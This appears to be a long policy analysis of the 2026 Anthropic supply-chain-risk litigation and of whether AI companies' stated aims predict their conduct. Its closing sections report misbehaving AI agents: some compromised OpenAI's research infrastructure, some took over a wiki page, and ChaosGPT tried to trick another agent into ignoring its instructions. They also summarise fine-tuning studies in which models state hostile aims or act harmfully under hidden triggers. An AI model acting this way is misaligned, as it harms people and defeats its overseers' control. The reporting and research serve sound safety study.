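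Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under the 2018 law. The challenge to the 2010 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's post went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. She provisionally blocked all three on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August.

### Judge Lin's ruling

To prove First Amendment retaliation, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

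Lin concluded from the officials' own words and actions that Hegseth wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and had announced the punishment on social media before anyone had written the assessment that was supposed to justify it. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

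Government lawyers replied that a silent refusal would have led to the same assessment of risk. Lin did not believe them, for two reasons. Anthropic had kept the same restrictions for two years while the Department praised Claude and raised the company's clearances. The lawyers had also said in another filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, whatever the contract allowed, and Anthropic could not have removed that danger by signing.

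The government can restrict the speech of its employees and contractors more than that of the public, because it must run its own operations. Lin held that the Department could not rely on this power, since the measures went far beyond ending a contract. They shut Anthropic out of agencies with no part in national security, and Hegseth's post told private companies to stop trading with it. The government's lawyers conceded that no law authorised that instruction.

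The argument for expecting sabotage had weakened by then. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or change Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered that it cannot reach a model once the Department has installed it, and no one disputed this. An installed model does not change, and the Department and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version, but they accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. The only remaining ground was the Department's distrust of Anthropic, and Lin found no "articulable basis" for thinking the company would sabotage anything.

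She also held that the 2010 law did not cover Anthropic, because Congress had aimed it at covert acts and hacking, and a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its terms. Officials had contradicted themselves too. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, which would imply that Claude was essential, and in April the White House discussed working with the company on its Mythos model.

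Lin found that Anthropic had received no notice of the case against it before it lost its right to compete for federal work. Officials may skip notice in an emergency, but she saw no sign of one. She relied partly on a decision the D.C. Circuit itself had made nine days earlier, which required the government to warn the Chinese company Hesai before listing it as a military company.

The finding on less intrusive measures was probably the most straightforward. Hegseth had stated that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the Department's file, including Michael's memo, discussed one. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees also omitted the explanation that the law requires. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude. The Department argued that this would not stop its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Michael's memo had not raised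 that problem, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already seem to provide ways to deal with it.

Her order left the Department free to choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The judges in Washington had been more cautious from the start, refusing in April to suspend the 2018 designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Department obtains AI during a war.

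Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, issued on 25 September 2026, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Their reading of the 2018 law depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow written principles that the company calls a constitution. Katsas held that a company that does this manipulates how its product works, so it was a "certainty", and not only a risk, that Anthropic would manipulate Claude.

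Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that Congress had people with bad motives in mind. The majority answered that "manipulate" appears twice in the definition and does not always imply a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas said he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". He said the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, published by myMotherLode. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, because that law uses the word "adversary".

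The majority then found "ample support" for the Department's fears. Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The best-known incident involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Lin had dismissed it as a misunderstanding that Anthropic corrected. Katsas also gave weight to the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with installed models. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough for the majority that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

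Judges Katsas and Rao had already worried about the technology's unpredictability at the hearing in May. Katsas said of Claude that "it might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason for an army to be careful with language models, but it is less clearly a reason to exclude one supplier, since other suppliers' models are unpredictable too.

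The majority also rejected Anthropic's other objections. It accepted Hegseth's finding that immediate designation was the only reasonable option. It also held that the Department had promptly told the company about the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair chance to respond. The 2018 law allowed Hegseth to postpone notice because he had declared the matter urgent. Anthropic pointed out that the Department was meanwhile requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. That looks odd in an emergency, although replacing software already in use takes time.

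Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion was serious enough to count as retaliation, but he saw no causal link between the two. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had still awarded it a large contract. The Department had also kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic finally refused the clause. Katsas wrote that the "pungent" language of Hegseth's post was a poor guide to whether the exclusion was lawful. In any case, most of the post was about the refusal, which Hegseth had called a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the Pentagon.

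Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Volokh reports that she concluded the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it was also retaliation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports instead that she argued Anthropic "did fall within" the definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly a mistake, since that was the majority's position and would have given her no reason to dissent. It also conflicts with her remarks at the May hearing, as reported by Courthouse News. She called the designation "a spectacular overreach", observed that Congress had written the law with hostile nations and other bad actors in mind, and saw no "maliciousness, malintent or sabotage" from Anthropic.

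Others share her doubts about the majority's broad reading of the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although the words Congress used describe different threats. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors are now less certain what might make them a risk.

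### Speech, conduct or a forecast

The courts disagreed about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk because the two laws were worded differently. That doesn't explain their disagreement about retaliation, since both cases involved the same First Amendment, the same posts and the same people. On retaliation, the judges were answering the factual question of whether Anthropic would have been treated the same way if it had refused without saying anything in public.

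Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had advocated its position long before its final refusal, while Lin pointed out that the restrictions were old and only the public quarrel was new. Both were right, but neither argument settles whether the government was reacting to the refusal or to the quarrel, because Amodei gave his final refusal and his reasons for it in the same public statement on 26 February. A company that had quietly refused the same clause would be a better test, but Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

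The timing partly supports Katsas. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, and offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted the clause. He would have had less reason to make that offer if he had mainly wanted to punish criticism. But newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks, so the threat did not come before the publicity.

The scope of the measures supports Lin's view. A refused military contract term might explain why the Department barred Claude from military work, but not why the president barred it from every other agency or why Hegseth told defence contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Department's supply chain, while Lin was reviewing all the measures. It is possible that Hegseth would have excluded Anthropic from military systems even if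 it had said nothing publicly, and that the other measures were punishment.

Lawyers could describe Anthropic's refusal as conduct, as speech, or as evidence of what the company will do later. Refusing to sign is conduct, and both courts accepted that a buyer who cannot get the terms it wants may go elsewhere. Publicly explaining the refusal is speech, and both courts accepted that it is protected. The third description matters most for restrictions based on declared aims. When a company announces what it will not allow, a customer may treat the announcement as evidence of its future behavior. The First Amendment does not generally forbid this, since prosecutors may use a defendant's words to prove intent.

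Anthropic's public refusal was excellent evidence that it would keep objecting to autonomous weapons. It was also fairly good evidence that Anthropic might one day train a model to refuse to operate them, which Katsas thought the Department could reasonably fear. But it was poor evidence of secret sabotage, because a company that plans to corrupt its customer's software has every reason to sign whatever terms the customer proposes. Anthropic's openness should therefore count in its favour under the 2010 law, though it counts against the company under the 2018 law as Katsas reads it.

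Katsas's reading partly resembles the view that rules should follow what a system does, because it makes the supplier's motives irrelevant. But a rule about capability is meant to apply to everyone who crosses a threshold. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests and so manipulates its product in this sense, which means the Department could choose which of them to exclude. It would most easily notice a developer that had announced its limits. A rival that quietly trained the same limits into its model would be more dangerous to soldiers who depended on it but less likely to be designated, at least until testing or a failure in the field exposed the limits.

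Defenders of the designation think this misses what an army needs. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the Department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical software "reserves control over lawful military uses". Commanders can't stop mid-operation to argue about terms of service. Michael said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits, and if his account is correct, he had reason to be alarmed.

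This is a strong argument for not buying Claude, but the law also requires the secretary to find that no milder measure would work. The Department could have ended its agreement, bought from a competitor and used its contracts to ban Claude from weapons. It is unclear whether those steps would have been enough, especially for contractors who had already built Claude into their products. Lin objected that nobody in the Department appeared to have debated this.

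It is also strange that accepting the clause would have ended the security risk. Acceptance would not have changed the model, and the government told Lin that contractual rights would not remove its fear of hidden changes. Acceptance might have reassured the Department about Anthropic's attitude. If that was why it mattered, the exclusion rested largely on an attitude that the company had declared, along with a few refusals that it had already fixed.

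### Rehearing and appeal

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) assessed the company's chances in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent probably makes a rehearing more likely. If the judges agree to rehear the case, they will normally set aside the September judgment in the meantime.

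A think tank allied with Trump has urged them to refuse. Its brief cites Anthropic's own statements about the threats advanced AI poses to the world, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026). Katsas had been careful to say that the company's support for AI regulation was not the reason for the exclusion, so an argument based on its warnings about AI could be awkward for the government.

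In California, the government appealed Lin's provisional order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on 2 April. It did not ask for an emergency stay, and the parties agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal is probably moot now that Lin has replaced the provisional order with a permanent injunction. After the D.C. Circuit ruled, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported that there had been no further action in Lin's case.

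For now, the 2018 designation is in force and the 2010 one is not. The Department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in work for the Department. Other federal agencies can still buy it, and defence contractors can use it for their other customers.

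## Whether AI developers do what they say they will do

The appeals court in Washington let the Department of War treat Anthropic's stated limits as evidence of how the company would behave later. Lawmakers who quote AI executives also assume that statements predict behavior, but how well they do depends on what the executive said. AI companies have mostly tried to build what they said they would build. They have been less reliable about meeting the dates they gave, and least reliable about keeping promises to hold back.

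### Building superintelligence

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way", according to a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained.

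Some critics treat such statements as advertising. Commenting on an earlier Altman post, Futurism observed that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI) fits with OpenAI's need for ever more money and computing power. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) put the company's computing plans at $1.4 trillion, and anyone trying to raise that much has a reason to exaggerate.

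But the companies' spending suggests that they mean what they say. PPC Land reported that Meta put $14.8 billion into Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new superintelligence unit. VentureBeat described pay offers to individual researchers of several hundred million dollars, and reportedly a billion in one case. Meta would be unlikely to pay that much if superintelligence were only a slogan. The hiring is better evidence of the aim than the data centres are, since a firm that wanted only better chatbots and advertising would buy many of the same chips.

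Meta's history shows that such a declaration can predict what a company will attempt without predicting the result. Forrester's *Meta* traces the company's reinvention from a social media company to a metaverse company and then to a superintelligence company. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 and went on to lose tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality, which never became the mass market that Zuckerberg had forecast. For a law meant to stop dangerous attempts, knowing what a company will attempt is more useful than knowing whether it will succeed, but it doesn't tell a regulator how urgent the matter is.

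### Deadlines

OpenAI has given outsiders unusually clear dates to check. In October 2025 Altman said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that it might "totally fail".

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defined an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

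Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. The October target had specified that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, a condition OpenAI dropped from its September definition. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once.

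OpenAI probably still did what it said it would, though by a definition that would have been hard to fail. Human interns need supervision too, and Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told The Information in July (*Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*) that he would pick OpenAI's latest model over a human intern for most tasks.

Altman told TIME that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*). A year earlier he had called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to a timeline of AGI forecasts by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. The newsletter Latent Space normally avoids the subject because the term is so ill-defined, but its *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) told readers to "start the clock". Because the system will be internal and Altman decides what counts as AGI, nobody outside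 the company will be able to show on 31 December that he was wrong.

Lockwood's timeline includes a similar case from Anthropic. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. In 2026 he expected "powerful AI" in "much less than 5 years". The later forecast is compatible with the earlier one but allows for a later date.

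A loosely worded forecast can still be informative. Altman wrote in 2025 that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Readers who dismissed his forecast as salesmanship were wrong. He was more cautious in his next prediction, that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world.

### People who welcome a successor

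Richard Sutton, whose talk *AI Succession* urged people to embrace a handover from humanity to AI, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or AI-enhanced people is inevitable. He reasoned that humanity has no single government or agreed view of how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will tend to gain resources and power over time.

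All of that is a forecast, and someone horrified by the prospect could agree with every step. It becomes something like an aim because Sutton also thinks the change would be good. Other writers start with the preference. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic, helped to start the online movement called effective accelerationism, whose 2022 manifesto disclaims any particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should be glad to let it decide the future. He also wants governments to restrain the race to build AGI, because he thinks a rushed successor would probably be unworthy. A law against everyone who hopes for succession would therefore apply to Faggella, even though he supports regulation.

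A restriction based on declared aims would also have to deal with hearsay. Elon Musk has often said that Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for putting human beings ahead of digital minds. Page would be by far the most powerful person on this list, but the story comes from Musk, a former friend who now runs a rival company.

The people who run the largest laboratories say the opposite in public. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they strongly disagreed with a gradual handover of control to AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang has urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society. Altman wrote in a 2017 essay that humanity might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, but it would be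 unfair to cite this against him, since he presented it as a fate that people might escape by merging with machines.

Nobody who openly holds the aim most people would find alarming is known to control a frontier laboratory, so there is no record with which to test declarations of this kind. Sutton shared the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward that every leading laboratory uses. But since 2023 he has worked with Keen Technologies, a start-up that had raised $20 million, a tiny fraction of what the leading laboratories spend.

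### Promises to slow down

The older promises of restraint have a poor record. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Former staff later told reporters that the team never received anything close to that, and the company dissolved it within a year. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that dropped the commitment to stop regardless of what competitors did. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, after incorporating his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

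Promises made in 2026 have held up better. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard. On 20 July, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Business Today reports that OpenAI also halted a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

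OpenAI's own figures show that a pause on one family of models can leave a company's training as a whole almost as fast as before. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure systems after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class training fell by 59.2%. Researchers found other uses for the chips, and the computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss.

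Astra was on sale within a month. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that it was the first model OpenAI had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote the same week that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI did pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

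On 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic made new commitments. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and Altman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The next day he told an Amazon conference that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027 (Business Standard, *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*, 2026). His call for limits is consistent with that forecast if the limits are still far off, but OpenAI has not said where they would be. Anthropic's commitment was more concrete. Playtech's *Sam Altman avertizează că AI-ul evoluează prea repede și cere limite* reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei admitted that he had earlier supported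 60 days.

Competition explains much of this. A company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping while its rivals carry on, so executives often make their offers to stop conditional. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and Amodei has said something similar. Nobody can test these offers until the condition is met, and a law that bound every developer would at least meet it within one country.

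On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord on controls and outside audits. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the signatories say they will carry out the measures whether or not a law requires them to. Ten weeks is too short a time to judge whether they are doing so.

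### What the data centre bill quotes

Sanders's bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, S. 4214, opens with two lists of statements and actions, mostly by executives, as grounds for the moratorium, but hardly any of these are aims.

The first list covers ten people and consists mainly of forecasts. Bill Gates predicts that humans "won't be needed for most things", and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI expects AI to automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, thinks AI will eliminate half of white-collar jobs in the United States, but he is not describing what Ford intends to build. Geoffrey Hinton, a critic of the race, warns of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

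Two of the entries concern plans. Jeff Bezos has "reportedly" pushed Amazon's staff to imagine full automation, with plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. That is an aim, but it is reported second-hand and has little to do with superintelligence. For Zuckerberg, Sanders quotes no words and cites only a data centre the size of Manhattan that Meta is building in Louisiana. Larry Ellison's remark that citizens will behave well "because we're constantly recording and reporting everything that is going on" is the hardest entry to classify. Ellison chairs Oracle, which sells databases and computing services to governments, so the remark might be a sales pitch rather than a warning.

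The second list contains calls for regulation or a pause, including the 2023 letter that Musk signed and the later *Statement on Superintelligence*. Executives are more believable when they ask for limits on their own industry than when they boast about it, because the limits could cost them money. However, a large company may also welcome rules that burden its smaller rivals.

Both lists leave out the clearest declarations of aims. Sanders does not quote Altman calling OpenAI a superintelligence research company, or Zuckerberg's memo about leading the way. The omission makes sense because the bill is concerned as much with jobs and electricity prices as with extinction, and a forecast can be a good reason to pass a general law. But using the same lists to choose which companies to restrict would penalise Amodei largely for having warned people.

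### A word that now covers everything

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the text of the order in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The order defines the new term the same way an existing statute defines AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set, so it would cover a program that recommends films.

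Suppose Congress passed a law restricting any organisation that declares it is building superintelligence. Read literally, the law would cover the Department of Energy, which has announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", as Giella reports. It might also cover contractors who had copied the government's vocabulary into their bids. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises companies to choose their terms carefully in federal proposals, because under the order agencies "will not acknowledge" the old ones. A company that really was building superintelligence could claim that it had only used the official word for software.

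Judges read words in context and would dismiss the most far-fetched of these cases, but lawyers could argue over the rest for years. The meaning also varies from place to place. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu says that Congress will reserve the new term for models that have come close to true superintelligence. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, Trump announced in November that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would soon make "Super Intelligence" mandatory, but did not say for whom. If the commission required listed companies to use the term, investors could not learn from it what any of them wanted to build.

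A change of vocabulary makes no difference to the bills to ban superintelligence, because they define it by what a system can do.

### When candour is expensive

Companies announce that they are building superintelligence partly because the goal attracts researchers, investors and the attention of governments. If the announcement also brought restrictions, some would stop making it. More would stop if the law restricted only developers that declare the aim, because each could avoid the restrictions by saying nothing. If the law bound every developer, one company would gain little by keeping quiet, although the industry as a whole might prefer that nobody gave lawmakers statements to quote.

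The tobacco industry shows that a company can publicly contradict its internal view decades later. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker, wrote in an internal memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 its chief executive told Congress under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive. The memo became public that year, after a paralegal had secretly copied thousands of the company's documents.

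Nobody has found a document like that at an AI company, but companies choose what to reveal. Kahn reports that in the days before OpenAI published its detailed figures on automated research, evidence emerged that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had not disclosed it. Hiding the whole aim would be harder, because a developer has to order chips, find electricity and tell new researchers what they will work on.

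Mandatory disclosure is one remedy. OpenAI supports a version of it, saying that companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. A California law that took effect in January 2026 already requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. Both measures require companies to disclose facts rather than aims. This is sensible, because a company required to state its aims would give a general answer, such as that it hopes to benefit humanity.

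Governments also have a constitutional reason to ask developers for facts rather than aims. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the part of another California law that made social networks report how they defined hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to speak on contested subjects. American courts are more willing to let a government require factual, uncontroversial information about a product. A rule requiring developers to report the size of their training runs would therefore probably be safer in court than one requiring them to say whether they want superintelligence.

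Companies that sell shares to the public must also disclose the risks that matter to buyers, and Anthropic's prospectus lists "existential risk to humanity" among them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Arnold & Porter warns that a listed company that departs from a public commitment could face action by the SEC, and that regulators or private parties could sue over deceptive practices. This legal risk would make promises like those in the White House accord more credible. It would also make companies more reluctant to make promises unless a law required them all to, as California's does with safety frameworks, though each developer there writes its own framework.

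All these rules depend on companies reporting honestly, so employees need to be able to contradict the official account safely. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. California's law now protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger. The law would not obviously protect an engineer who leaked a plan to build superintelligence, because the plan is legal and the engineer would have to show that it was dangerous.

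Disclosure and whistleblowing fail in different ways. Reports give regulators comparable figures from every company, but only on the questions lawmakers thought to ask. A whistleblower may reveal something nobody had thought of, but usually knows one part of the company and may have no documents. For example, outsiders can neither confirm nor dismiss Jacob Coxon's claim that executives sound more frightened in private than in the press. An official with the power to demand internal papers could do so. Sanders's data centre bill would let the energy secretary issue subpoenas and inspect sites, but only to check matters such as water use, wages and electricity demand, not what the company plans to train there.

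## When an AI system states a harmful aim

An investigator who doubts a company's account of its aims can check it against internal papers, spending and the memories of former staff. There is much less evidence for checking an aim that a language model states, and it is often unclear whose aim the statement expresses.

An AI system may write a hostile sentence because a user asked for it, or because a company gave the system a character to play, such as the villain in a game. It may also imitate the murderous robots in its training data when asked about machines taking over. Or training may have left it with a lasting tendency to choose harmful options in many situations. Only a sentence with this last cause helps much in predicting what the system will do for its next user.

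Chatbots usually choose among likely words partly at random. The same model can therefore give opposite answers to the same question, even at the same time, since a company may be running thousands of copies. Listeners suspect a lie or a change of mind when a person contradicts themselves, but a model's contradiction may result only from this randomness. A regulator would learn more from how often a model states an aim, and under what conditions, than from any single quotation.

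### ChaosGPT and Moltbook

In April 2023 someone set up an agent called ChaosGPT using Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model plan and carry out tasks by itself. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the user told it to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapon and chose the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb. It enlisted a second agent to help with the research. When that agent replied that it was concerned only with peace, ChaosGPT tried and failed to trick it into ignoring its instructions. Its only effect on the world was two tweets, one saying that humans must be eliminated, posted to an account with 19 followers. Twitter later suspended the account.

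The user had typed in the aim, so the model's declaration was evidence about the user, not the model. That evidence wasn't strong, because the user may have wanted an entertaining video.

Posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, were harder to trace. Within days, an agent called Evil posted "The AI Manifesto: Total Purge", which called for human extinction. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* reports that the post received tens of thousands of upvotes but little discussion, and that another agent mocked it.

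Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, investigated whether agents had come up with such posts by themselves. Most Moltbook agents run on software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. If an agent posts at irregular times, a person has probably been prompting it. Li used this pattern to classify 9,838 agents that had each posted at least five times. About 15% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 55% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li then traced six phenomena that had made headlines, including the manifestos against humanity, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

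Irregular timing does not prove that a person wrote a post, and an agent that posts on a regular schedule may still not be acting independently, because its owner can write its personality file. But other evidence also suggests human involvement. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Journalists found that an exposed database let people post as any agent.

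Most of what agents wrote about people was much milder. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 21 expressions of pro-human sentiment for every anti-human one in the site's first days. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) looked only at sentences that generalise about humans, in an archive of more than a million posts, and found that 40–46% of them were negative. The usual complaint was that humans are slow, unreliable or not very clever, and calls for extinction were rare.

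Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February because of the security breach, not the manifesto. The manifesto did not stop Meta from buying the site in March and hiring its founders, according to Fortune (2026).

### Asking the model

A model can also state a harmful aim that nobody prompted. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples) on about 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of open questions unrelated to code, and some of those answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful answers to the same questions. The researchers had trained the model only to write insecure code, so its hostile statements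 came from a wider change in its behavior.

If that is right, asking a model about its aims could be a useful test. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tried this on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They fine-tuned each model on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 insecure programs, then tried to reverse the effect by training it on correct versions. At every stage they gave the model provocative prompts and scored its worst answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. They also asked it to choose between harmless and harmful options, such as whether it would prefer to avoid harm or accept harm that served its goals. Across 15 versions of the models, those that stated more harmful intentions also tended to give more harmful answers, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

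After the repair, the models' stated intentions matched their harmfulness much less closely. In the models trained on trivia, harmful intentions fell from 0.92 to 0.09, close to the untouched models' score of zero, but harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, about six times the original level. The largest model recovered better than the two smaller ones. Anyone who had relied on the models' stated intentions would have thought all three were almost fully repaired. The experiment measured only harmful text, because the researchers gave the models no tools to act with.

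A model may pass such an interview and still state harmful aims elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the standard questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip. In another test, they mixed insecure code into ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for answers laid out like computer code, the rate was 25% for GPT-4o and 43% for GPT-4.1. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove the effect.

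These experiments were small and artificial, and OpenAI has since replaced the models they used. Still, the problem probably applies to larger models, because a developer cannot inspect every training example and does not know which cue to try. Harmful answers are therefore stronger evidence of a problem than harmless answers are of safety.

### When the stated aim is harmless

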